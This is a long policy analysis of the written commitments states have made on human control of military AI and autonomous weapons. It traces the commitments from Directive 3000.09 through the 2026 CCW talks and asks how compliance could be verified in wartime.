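# Verifying Written Commitments on Military AI in Wartime Operations

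## What have states promised about human control of military AI?

Military artificial intelligence is any computer system that armed forces use to recognize patterns, make predictions or choose between actions. Examples range from software that schedules aircraft repairs to weapons that find and strike targets on their own. Since 2012, governments have issued written commitments about the role people must keep when armed forces use these systems, especially in the use of force. Some are orders from a defense ministry to its own staff, others are joint declarations by groups of states, and a few come from talks at the United Nations. Nearly all promise human judgment, responsibility or control in some form, but almost none gives anyone outside the armed forces concerned a way to check whether people kept that control once the fighting began.

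### Weapons, software and the law of attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A simple example is the Israeli Harpy drone, which since the early 1990s has been able to fly over an area, detect an enemy radar by its signal and destroy it without an operator choosing that particular radar. A decision-support system is software that gathers data, proposes targets or ranks options, while a person makes the formal decision. US forces use the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on a single map and marks objects that may be targets. An officer then decides whether to act on a mark.

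Writers often describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the cycle of finding, deciding on and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected, as when a missile homes in on the aircraft a pilot chose. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's official categories: "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" to full autonomy.

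The match is only rough, because the labels depend on how forces use a weapon as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drones of the US company Anduril, which can recognize and track targets and carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the operator "in the loop". Someone who recovered an Altius from a battlefield could learn what it can do, but not which procedure its crew had followed. In a similar disagreement over the civil war in Libya, some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces with no data link to an operator, but the manufacturer, STM,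 disputes that the weapon acted autonomously.

The law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) places three duties on the people who attack, whatever weapon they use. Distinction requires them to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as choosing a less destructive weapon or calling off an attack when the target turns out to be civilian. Software can help with all three, for instance by classifying a vehicle. But proportionality in particular requires weighing lives against military advantage, which the law leaves to a commander's judgment.

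One of the precautions is target verification, which means that before an attack, the attacker must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective. In compliance verification, someone other than the party that made a commitment gathers evidence that the party kept it. For example, an officer verifies a target by comparing a software mark with fresh drone video, while an inspector verifies compliance by later obtaining the log and checking whether the officer ever opened the video. Pentagon documents also use the phrase "verification and validation" for engineers' tests of whether hardware and software meet their requirements.

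### The American directive

The oldest of the main texts is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense. It binds only the US Defense Department. The department published a revised version in January 2023, and its officials presented the changes as modest. The department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), said the core of the directive remained unchanged. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, described the changes to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". According to Breaking Defense, he attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The definition of an autonomous weapon also barely changed. The 2012 wording, which FAS (the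 Federation of American Scientists) recorded at the time, referred to a weapon acting without further intervention by "a human operator". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) says only "an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

The central commitment is to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". Most later American texts and several international ones borrow from this phrase.

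In a 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said there was no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. "Judgment" refers to broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. On this reading, a commander who sends a weapon into a defined area for a defined time, knowing how it behaves, may have exercised enough judgment without seeing the target it eventually hits.

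The sentence also regulates how weapons are designed, so a crew that never used the judgment its weapon allowed would not violate it. The crew might violate another provision, which requires people who authorize or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. Under either provision, though, anyone checking a particular strike would first need to know what level of judgment the Pentagon had considered appropriate for that weapon in that setting, and the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish this.

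The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is firmer. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A Just Security article argues that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly an operator must bound such a group. The directive's glossary is clearer on one point than that criticism allows. It gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a specific group, and expressly excludes a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. An order to hit any armored vehicle would not qualify. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The glossary does not settle whether the operator has still selected the targets if the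 swarm hunts for the tanks one by one, and which set of rules applies depends on the answer.

The directive also does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Most decision-support software would fall under the last exclusion, even when an attack depends on its output. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the AI-enabled "kill chain", the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. That change would bring a system such as Maven under rules that its makers and users can now regard as not applying to them.

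The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, although many people believe it does. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz said in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service makes the same correction to news reports. Fully autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, who can seek a waiver of that review in cases of urgent military need. Just Security infers from the directive that the US does not currently authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapon, but acknowledges that the department has never said so directly. The more cautious conclusion is that no approval has become public. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, accepted that the department was serious about having policies and processes, but judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns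 that autonomous weapons raise.

### Principles and declarations, 2019 to 2026

Early international commitments emphasized human responsibility more than human control. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers, adopted eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. They agreed that the law of armed conflict applies fully to such weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions on their use because accountability cannot pass to machines. They left the form of "human-machine interaction" open. Stronger language on control was left out deliberately, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Its article *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, which covers an outcome document from the same expert talks, reports that both countries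 objected to references to human control as a critical issue for discussion.

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Unlike the directive, they cover the department's AI in general, including decision-support software. Personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and stay responsible for what the AI does. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel understand the technology and that methods and data sources are auditable. "Governable" means that people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. A checker could establish whether an audit trail and an off switch exist, but the audits are meant for the department's own staff.

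NATO's members adopted much of this vocabulary in October 2021, when they agreed six principles of responsible use in an AI strategy. They repeated the phrase about judgment and care and added a commitment to clear human responsibility. Their principle on explainability and traceability also provides for verification and validation at the NATO or national level. It is one of the few provisions in these texts under which a body above a single state might examine a system. But this is engineering verification, and a member can satisfy the principle by doing it alone.

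The US State Department then extended the American approach to other states through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It presented a first version in February 2023 and issued the final one on November 9, 2023. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. It covers military AI broadly. Endorsing states pledge to use AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train personnel not to simply defer to a machine's output. They also pledge to make systems auditable by their own defense personnel and to release information about how they carry out the commitments, though each state decides what information is appropriate to release.

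A parallel series of summits is called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the first, hosted by the Netherlands in The Hague in February 2023, governments including the US and China signed a general Call to Action that kept humans responsible and accountable. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, but not China, backed a longer Blueprint for Action, with language on "appropriate human involvement" and on human judgment and control over the use of force. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the about 85 governments present signed the text, and neither the US nor China did. The A Coruña text, which has the fewest signatories of the three, takes a small step toward outside checking by encouraging states to share information about their national oversight arrangements where security allows.

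The Paris declaration of February 2025, which France promoted at its AI summit, has the strongest wording. Its signatories, about two dozen states, reject leaving a life-and-death decision to a weapon that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Because of the word "completely", the promise arguably still allows a weapon with only a nominal supervisor.

| Text | Legal force | Wording on human control | Outside checking |
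|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Binds the Defense Department only | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | None; internal reviews and tests |
| UN guiding principles (2019) | Non-binding, by consensus | Humans remain responsible for decisions on weapons | None; states review their own weapons |
| US ethical principles (2020) | Department policy | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care"; ability to deactivate | None; relevant personnel can audit |
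| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment by members | Judgment and care; clear human responsibility | Engineering checks by NATO or the member itself |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Non-binding | Use within a responsible human chain of command | None; states release what they think appropriate |
| REAIM documents (2023, 2024, 2026) | Non-binding | Human responsibility; "appropriate human involvement" (2024) | None; 2026 text encourages sharing of information |
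| Paris declaration (2025) | Non-binding | No life-and-death decision completely outside human control | None |

### The order to rewrite the directive

The United States is now revising its part of this structure. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He ordered the secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. He also rescinded the Biden-era national security memorandum on AI and announced a classified annex. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that former Pentagon officials saw the memorandum as a product of the government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its model.

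The memorandum contains little on human control in the sense used in the earlier texts. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". AI must also be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. This definition is of some use to a checker because monitoring and correction tend to leave traces, but it does not require a person to decide anything before an attack. The memorandum mentions human oversight once, in a complaint that competitors have shown little regard for it. The section on accountability covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the privacy of Americans, but does not specifically address the people whom a strike might hit.

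The 90 days ran out on September 3, 2026. No new version of the directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. The secretary may still have met the deadline with an unpublished revision. A 2023 law requires him to notify the defense committees of Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so the committees could know of such a revision.

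The Pentagon is expanding its drone forces without waiting for the rules that govern them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a November 30 memo that plans a new four-star headquarters over the military's scattered drone programs. The command is to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. The mission in the memo includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

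### Two more years in Geneva

States have dealt with military AI in separate processes at the UN. In June 2026, they held informal exchanges of views on military AI as a whole, including decision-support systems, with no mandate to draft rules. Drafting takes place under the CCW and covers only lethal autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons under the CCW since 2014, and since 2017 in a formal Group of Governmental Experts. From 2023, the group's mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument (United Nations, 2025).

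By December 2025 the experts had provisional consensus on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons joined with other technology into a single system that can find, choose and attack a target without intervention. Their draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the warning that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. They adopted a final report on September 4, 2026, and according to a United Nations transcript, the conference's preparatory committee heard that the group had reached consensus on a set of elements. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the same report heavily watered down. Both descriptions can be true, because a group that needs consensus often reaches it by removing what somebody opposes.

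The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what would follow. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, a critic of the process, gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday delegates tried a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At around two on Saturday morning, November 21, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

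The expert group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. According to the legal news service Jurist, the conference's Swiss president and the Swiss foreign ministry defended this as a "significant step forward", arguing that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, from "elements of an instrument" to an instrument. It still does not settle whether the result will be binding, the question that matters most to the treaty's supporters.

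The United States prefers non-binding norms and does not support a ban. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automated identification and tracking can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Russia contends that humanitarian law already governs autonomous technology, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. The two governments' arguments differ but lead to much the same result, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened outcome to both. However, Russia seems to have been mainly responsible for the fight over particular words in the last hours of the talks.

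On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The majority argues that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Many states support having a treaty but far fewer support any given content, so estimates of the size of this camp vary with the question. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. During the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. According to the Congressional Research Service, only about 30 have called for a preemptive ban.

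The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of humanitarian law, wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target human beings or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. It issued a working paper on the critical elements of a binding instrument in August 2026, and it publicly regretted that the conference had not agreed "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days after the conference closed, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric made the organization's case to the UN Security Council. The ICRC's (2026) published statement is broader than the Geneva talks, covering any weapon, technology or method of war that would put hostilities beyond human control.

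Because the new mandate has so little fixed content, the experts could in principle write reporting or monitoring duties into the instrument, and perhaps some form of inspection. Every party would have to consent, including the two governments that removed words from the text in November.

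## What would verification in wartime require, and what stands in its way?

The promise that a human controls each use of force is too general to support a monitoring duty. It can be checked only after someone divides it into smaller claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

### Five claims about an attack

Researchers have already done much of this work, mainly to guide designers and commanders. The most detailed breakdown is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC. It reduces human control to two requirements. The user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects where it will operate, and must exercise judgment and intent in the specific attack. Users can meet these requirements by limiting the weapon's target types, area of operation and running time, by controlling the surroundings,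 for instance by keeping civilians out, and by supervising the weapon while it operates.

The AutoPractices project at the University of Southern Denmark, which drew on 47 legal, military, technical and other experts, prefers the term human agency. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) defines it as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects its use. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish) lists six dimensions identified by a NATO research team: freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behavior.

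These lists overlap enough to yield five claims that an inspector could examine for any one attack.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The person had the relevant information | A copy of what the screen showed and when; material the system held but did not display | Operating unit; intelligence services; the company or agency hosting the software |
| The person had time to weigh it | Time between display and decision; number of other decisions and machines the person was handling | Operating unit |
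| The person could refuse or stop the attack | Interface design; state and delay of the radio link; orders about refusals; earlier refusals and aborted attacks | Manufacturer; operating unit; higher command |
| The person understood the system's limits | Training records; test results and known faults that reached the person; interviews | Training and test bodies; manufacturer; the person |
| The system stayed within the bounds set | Orders and loaded settings; flight track; place, time and object of the strike | Higher command; the weapon itself; to some extent outsiders |

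Only the last claim leaves much evidence outside the attacker's hands. Journalists, the enemy or anyone with satellite images can establish where a crater is. But the only evidence of what an officer saw on a screen is in the attacker's computers and the officer's memory. Outsiders can therefore check the machine's behavior more easily than the officer's, though most of the promises concern the officer.

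The claims about information and time are easier to refute than to confirm. An officer who approved a target after five seconds cannot have watched the ten-minute video that came with it. Ten minutes would have given the officer time to watch it, but the officer might still have approved the target out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

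The NATO team also stresses that its dimensions are matters of degree, so an inspector would need thresholds. The literature offers a few, such as a staffing formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that Boulanin and colleagues cite. It requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. Three drones with one payload each would need seven people, and an inspector could check a unit's duty roster to see whether it had them. No state has promised such a number in the texts described above, and armed forces that buy drones to save personnel would probably reject this formula.

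A method for recording the results is easier to find. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026), a general framework for governing AI, proposes listing, for every control, the logs or documents that would prove it works, the person responsible and the schedule for checking. The checker then marks each control as supported, partially supported or unsupported. For attacks, a fourth mark, "refuted", would be useful to distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that lack evidence.

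With a decision-support system, the claims about the person concern the officer who accepts or rejects a proposed target. With an autonomous weapon, they concern whoever activates it without knowing the exact target, so control must depend more on the limits placed on the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues insist, however, that human involvement at earlier stages, such as design, cannot replace control measures at the point of use.

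Whether a weapon counts as remote-controlled or autonomous can itself depend on the evidence. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a supposedly remote-controlled weapon may in effect be autonomous if its user only rubber-stamps the machine's choices.

### What a wartime check has to withstand

A useful check would cover actual attacks and still work if the weapon or its radio link were lost. It would identify the software that was running, be hard for the inspected side to falsify, protect that side's legitimate secrets, and produce results soon enough to make a difference. War makes each of these requirements harder to meet, and some conflict with each other.

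An inspector judging an actual attack needs wording that separates a kept promise from a broken one, but vague wording often made the agreement possible. Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer giving a personal view in *Command Responsibility*, observes that ambiguous terms help diplomats reach consensus but have little value as legal obligations. The United States can read "meaningful human control" as carrying out the commander's intent, while a state wary of autonomous weapons can read it as direct control of everything the weapon does. Boardman and McNeish list nine nouns that people have used for the human role, from "participation" to "agency", and five adjectives to go with them.

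The phrase in the UN experts' draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", has the same weakness. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the talks asked delegates whether it covers control that a person exercises indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Whether a strike complies could depend on the answer. Negotiators have also dropped language that would have helped an inspector. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), objected to the deletion of a call for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". An inspector could at least test whether someone can trace an effect to its cause.

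Even if a commitment is clearly worded, an inspector might not find a single decision to examine. One drone may detect a vehicle, software on a distant server may classify it, an officer may approve it from a list, and a second weapon may fire. In its *A36 march GGE briefing note* (2025), the disarmament group Article 36 warned negotiators that the phrase "an integrated combination" could imply that all the functions of an autonomous weapon sit in one physical unit, when they may be more dispersed. Some of the parts may also belong to allies, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists among the special problems of defense.

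Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of judgments by developers, commanders and operators, with operators in some ways having the least control. It therefore argues that states must specify who exercises judgment, where and when. Otherwise, everyone involved could follow their own rules while nobody weighed the attack as a whole. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a condition that would catch this failure. As *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarizes it, outcomes must be traceable to a human who understood the system's capabilities.

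War also destroys evidence. A one-way attack drone's memory is destroyed when it explodes, and the enemy often holds the ground where the pieces fall. Transmitting data by radio during the flight could save some of it, but Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) note in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, that jamming, terrain or satellite orbits can cut military links for seconds to hours. Some common communication protocols fail silently in these conditions, so a record might be missing data without any sign of it. Engineers can have the device store data and forward it when the connection returns, but the stored data is lost if the device is destroyed first.

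Frequent updates make it hard to establish which software a system was running. Sofia and colleagues describe a mismatch between hardware that armed forces may keep for decades and software that changes within days or weeks. In their example, a system certified in 2025 will have to carry AI models trained on data from 2040. Different software versions, AI models and settings often coexist in the same fleet. An inspector who knows only the type of drone therefore knows little about its behavior, and an operator's training certificate may refer to a version the unit has since replaced.

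Purchasing rules do not reliably produce the missing records. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a hypothetical AI program through the planning steps of the Pentagon's main route for buying software, and compared it with an ordinary software program. The guidance handled modular design and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing models, and what should trigger retraining. Rules on human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents, which left each program office to interpret them. The study examined only documents, so some offices may do better in practice than their instructions require.

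The side being inspected holds most of the evidence and could edit it, lose it or never create it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that current AI commitments focus on self-verification, and argues that military uses need checks by several parties. A tamper-evident record would expose later changes but could not reveal an attack that nobody recorded. An inspector would have to treat a missing record as a finding in itself, though many records go missing in war for innocent reasons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting military systems with devices that prove how they behave, but concedes that a state could at any moment stop a device meant only for verification. Such a scheme might still hold if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other withdrew.

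States have a sound reason to classify the logs of their military AI systems, because a log that helps an inspector would also help an enemy. It could reveal a sensor's range, which intelligence sources fed a map, or which decoys the software mistakes for tanks. Sofia and colleagues warn that adversaries can probe for the conditions that testing missed. But classification would hide a breach equally well, and an outsider who is refused access cannot tell whether the state is protecting its forces or hiding a violation. Announcing limits on a weapon can also help an enemy. If a government says that its drones break off an attack when they lose their link, the enemy learns that jamming will protect the target.

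Time pressure makes the conflict with secrecy worse. A finding is most useful while the faulty software is still in service, which may be only weeks. Investigating a strike can easily take longer, and clearing the result for release adds more time. One solution would be to issue a quick confidential warning that a particular version malfunctions, and a fuller account of responsibility later. The warning could stay inside an alliance or even a single ministry, but the later account would have to be shared outside the ministry to count as compliance verification.

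### A drone that finishes its attack alone

Suppose an operator launches a one-way attack drone. Her orders allow her to attack armored vehicles inside a marked area for thirty minutes. She selects one vehicle on the video feed and orders the attack. Ninety seconds before impact, jamming cuts the radio link. The drone carries on, hits something and destroys itself.

In those ninety seconds, the drone may have followed the vehicle she selected, or it may have lost that vehicle behind some trees, searched the area and chosen another. Directive 3000.09, in the 2012 wording that Miller quotes, requires designers of semi-autonomous weapons to prevent the second case even when communications fail. A distant observer could not tell the two cases apart, because both would look like an explosion in the same field.

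Several of the claims can still be checked fairly well after the link is lost, provided that the ground station kept its records. The stored video shows what information the operator had when she chose the vehicle, and the time stamps show how long she had to consider it. Her training file would show whether anyone had taught her what this version of the drone does when it loses contact. But all this evidence concerns the moment of selection. If a bus stopped beside the vehicle in the final minute, the ground station would have no record of it, and the operator could not have taken it into account.

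The claim that she could stop the attack is false for the last ninety seconds, and the link log would prove it. Whether this breaks the promise depends on how one reads it. Miller accepts control exercised in advance. Before launch, a commander decides whether a weapon that loses contact should continue or stop, and may choose "continue" only if the circumstances would justify using the weapon without supervision. That instruction is a human decision, and an inspector could find it in the mission file.

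Other sources also accept prior control, but with conditions. Boulanin and colleagues say that users facing an adversary must plan for jamming, which increases the need for tighter target limits and a fail-safe, such as a command to return or self-destruct. Boardman and McNeish add that those who set the instructions must foresee the moral, ethical and legal problems that could arise. Sofia and colleagues want fallback behavior that is cautious by default and hands back control as soon as the link is restored, although they acknowledge that stopping can itself cause a mission to fail.

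The evidence partially supports the claim that the drone stayed within its bounds. The position of the crater and the time of the explosion show whether the attack fell within the permitted area and thirty-minute window. Wreckage may show that the target was an armored vehicle, but an inspector would need something like video from another drone to establish that it was the vehicle the operator had selected. Engineers could run the same software version in a simulator to estimate how often it switches targets after losing contact, but that estimate would not establish what happened on this flight.

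A unit that struck the wrong vehicle could also falsely claim that jamming had cut its communications link. Radio logs from neighboring units would help test the claim, as would the enemy's account of its own jamming, though the enemy also has reasons to lie.

Nearly everything an inspector can still check in this example existed on the ground before the link failed: the orders, the settings, the software version, the video and the instruction for lost contact. If the unit had to file the orders, settings and software version with another body before launch, those records would survive the explosion and any later attempt to alter them. Inspectors still would not know what the drone did in the last ninety seconds unless someone or something else had observed it.

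### Does command responsibility already cover this?

Many military lawyers would say that this search for new evidence rests on a mistaken idea of control. Commanders plan an operation, set limits, train their forces and answer for the result, but they have never controlled each pull of a trigger. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they are criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, of violations by their forces and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Miller proposes defining meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to meet this existing duty. The commander must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least the time and place of its operation, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

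Miller illustrates this with an imaginary autonomous anti-tank weapon that mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. On an open road, limiting when and where it operates may be enough, perhaps with roadblocks to keep civilians away. Nearer to a town, the commander might also have to mark areas where the weapon may not fire. In the town, if the weapon cannot reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles, a person may have to supervise it or approve its targets. The requirements become stricter as the danger to civilians grows, and a lawyer can state them fairly precisely at each stage. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) supports the change of emphasis, arguing that "control" poorly describes even human armies, where commanders delegate decisions to subordinates.

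This position is strong on two of the five claims. It requires commanders to understand the system's limits and to set bounds, and both duties produce documents. It requires information, time and a chance to stop the attack at the moment of force only where the circumstances demand supervision. Its supporters consider this a merit because a missile defense system may have to fire faster than anyone can deliberate. The position also partly addresses the problem of linked systems, because responsibility reaches every level of command and does not depend on identifying a single click that decided the attack.

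In the best-known objection, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that autonomous weapons can cause harm without any individual having the intent that criminal law requires, so states should bear responsibility. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* also recounts this argument. Miller replies that an action can be unforeseeable only once. A guided bomb may also go astray without anyone committing a crime, but the commander must then find out why, and cannot plead surprise if it keeps happening.

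Frequent updates weaken this reply. If the software changes every few weeks, a commander could claim each new failure was the first of its kind. A court might answer that anyone who knows how often the software changes should expect unexpected failures. But the court would need to know which version was running in each case, and the doctrine does not itself require anyone to record this.

Verification through command responsibility covers actual attacks, and it protects secrets well because the inquiry stays inside the armed forces. The inquiry could also be quick. But it has no special means of recovering what a destroyed drone recorded, and the chain of command that ordered the attack also collects the evidence. Miller expects inquiries into AI weapons to go to a high level with access to experts. This would put some distance between the investigators and the unit, but both would still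 belong to the same armed forces.

Defenders could fairly answer that foreign inspectors do not examine a bomber pilot's judgment of proportionality either, and that the law of war has always relied on states to investigate their own forces. This is a good argument against the claim that autonomous weapons create a wholly new legal gap, but it does not help outsiders determine whether a state has kept its additional promises about AI.

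Miller's model also depends on better evidence than armed forces may now have. He acknowledges that it is difficult, if not impossible, to reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did, and he argues that lawful use requires software that lets people review the reasons. Without such software, he writes, commanders who face an unexplained failure will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

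## What can reviews and tests before fielding establish?

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that finds and attacks armored vehicles in a marked area without an operator's approval. Under the current rules, lawyers must conduct a preliminary review and senior officials must approve the drone before formal development begins. Engineers must then test it, and ordinary soldiers must try it in conditions that resemble combat. After these tests, lawyers must complete their review and senior officials must approve the drone a second time before the Army fields it.

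### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Assaad and Dorsey's *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) says this duty arguably binds all states as customary law. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the Department of Defense's own *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires each military department to ensure that lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it intends to buy or modify. The directive does not require anyone to publish the result.

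The lawyers ask whether forces could lawfully use the drone as intended. They depend on engineers for much of the answer, because they cannot judge whether a weapon distinguishes tanks from buses without knowing how often it confuses them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) states that legal reviews lack adequate information where testing cannot keep pace with adoption.

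Even a well-informed review covers only the weapon and its intended use. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that proposed targets in Gaza, could in principle have satisfied the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. In their view, the harder legal problems came from how the army used the systems, especially how many targets the systems produced and how fast.

A single review before fielding may also no longer be enough, because machine-learning models may change after deployment. Users can change a system's purpose even if the model stays the same. Maven began as a tool for analyzing video, and its operators found by experimenting that they could use it for targeting. A lawyer who had approved the video analysis would have had no reason to examine the targeting use unless somebody reported the change.

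### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the approval before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the one before fielding. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports them. Its members are all federal employees or serving military personnel.

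At the first approval, officials examine a design and plans. They would have to verify that the drone's design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. The drone must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. At the second approval, when plans are no longer enough, the officials must verify that training, tactics and the operator's screen "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment, and that testers assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

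This second list comes closest, within the American rules, to examining human control before a weapon is fielded. It establishes that operators can exercise judgment with their equipment and training, and every later claim about what they did depends on that ability.

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
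- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The two exemptions for supervised weapons apply only when the targets are equipment, not people, but they may still be wide. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, the policy researcher Zachary Kallenborn imagines a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to defend itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval of the weapon, although tanks usually have people inside. Kallenborn said that much depends on what "defending" means.

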